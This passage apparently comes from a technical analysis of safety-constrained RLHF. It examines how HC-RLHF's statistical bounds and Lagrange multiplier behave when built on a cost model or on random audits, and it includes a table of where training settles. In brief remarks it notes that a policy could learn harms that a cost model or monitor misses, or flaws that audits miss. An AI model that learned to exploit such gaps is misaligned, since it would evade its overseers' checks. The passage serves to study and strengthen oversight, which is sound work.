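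The guarantee covers only the average score from the cost model, so a chatbot that learned to produce harm the cost model missed would still pass. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model only on comparisons, without safe or harmful labels, so a score of zero does not mark the boundary between safe and harmful responses.

Applying the bound to audit verdicts instead of model scores would remove this weakness, but HC-RLHF's formula fails when violations are rare. If 20 audits are all clean, their average and standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound is also zero. A policy with flaws in 10% of debates would produce 20 clean audits and pass 12% of the time, although the formula is supposed to limit such wrongful passes to 10%. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that does not assume a normal distribution. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's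 inequality would require about 11,500 clean audits to bring the bound down to 1%, while an exact calculation for yes-or-no verdicts would require about 230.

Even an exact bound works badly in the multiplier's update, because the 95% limit is still about 14% after 20 clean audits. With η = 40, λ would rise by at least 5.2 per update. Starting from the correct value of 50, it would double in 10 updates and pass 560 in 100. The fine for a caught flaw would then exceed 28,000, even though the policy had met its budget from the start.

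Pooling audits lowers the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. The table shows where the loop would settle if the trainer used this bound, computed from the latest audits, instead of the measured rate. It ignores the lag that pooling causes. The rewards follow the square-root curve, on which a policy at the 1% budget has a reward of 1.

| Audits pooled | Updates needed | True violation rate | λ | Average reward from flaws |
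|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | almost 0% | very large | almost 0 |
| 600 | 30 | 0.3% | 90 | 0.56 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.6% | 63 | 0.79 |
| 6,000 | 300 | 0.8% | 56 | 0.89 |

With fewer than about 300 audits, the limit cannot fall below the budget, so λ rises forever. A trainer who wants a safety margin could instead keep the ordinary estimate and lower the budget to 0.5%. On the same curve, λ would settle at about 71 and the reward at 0.71, without the long delay of pooling thousands of audits.

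A bound based on fresh random audits doesn't depend on a monitor or a cost model, so the policy cannot evade it by learning to exploit errors in either one. The policy can still learn to produce flaws that the audits miss.
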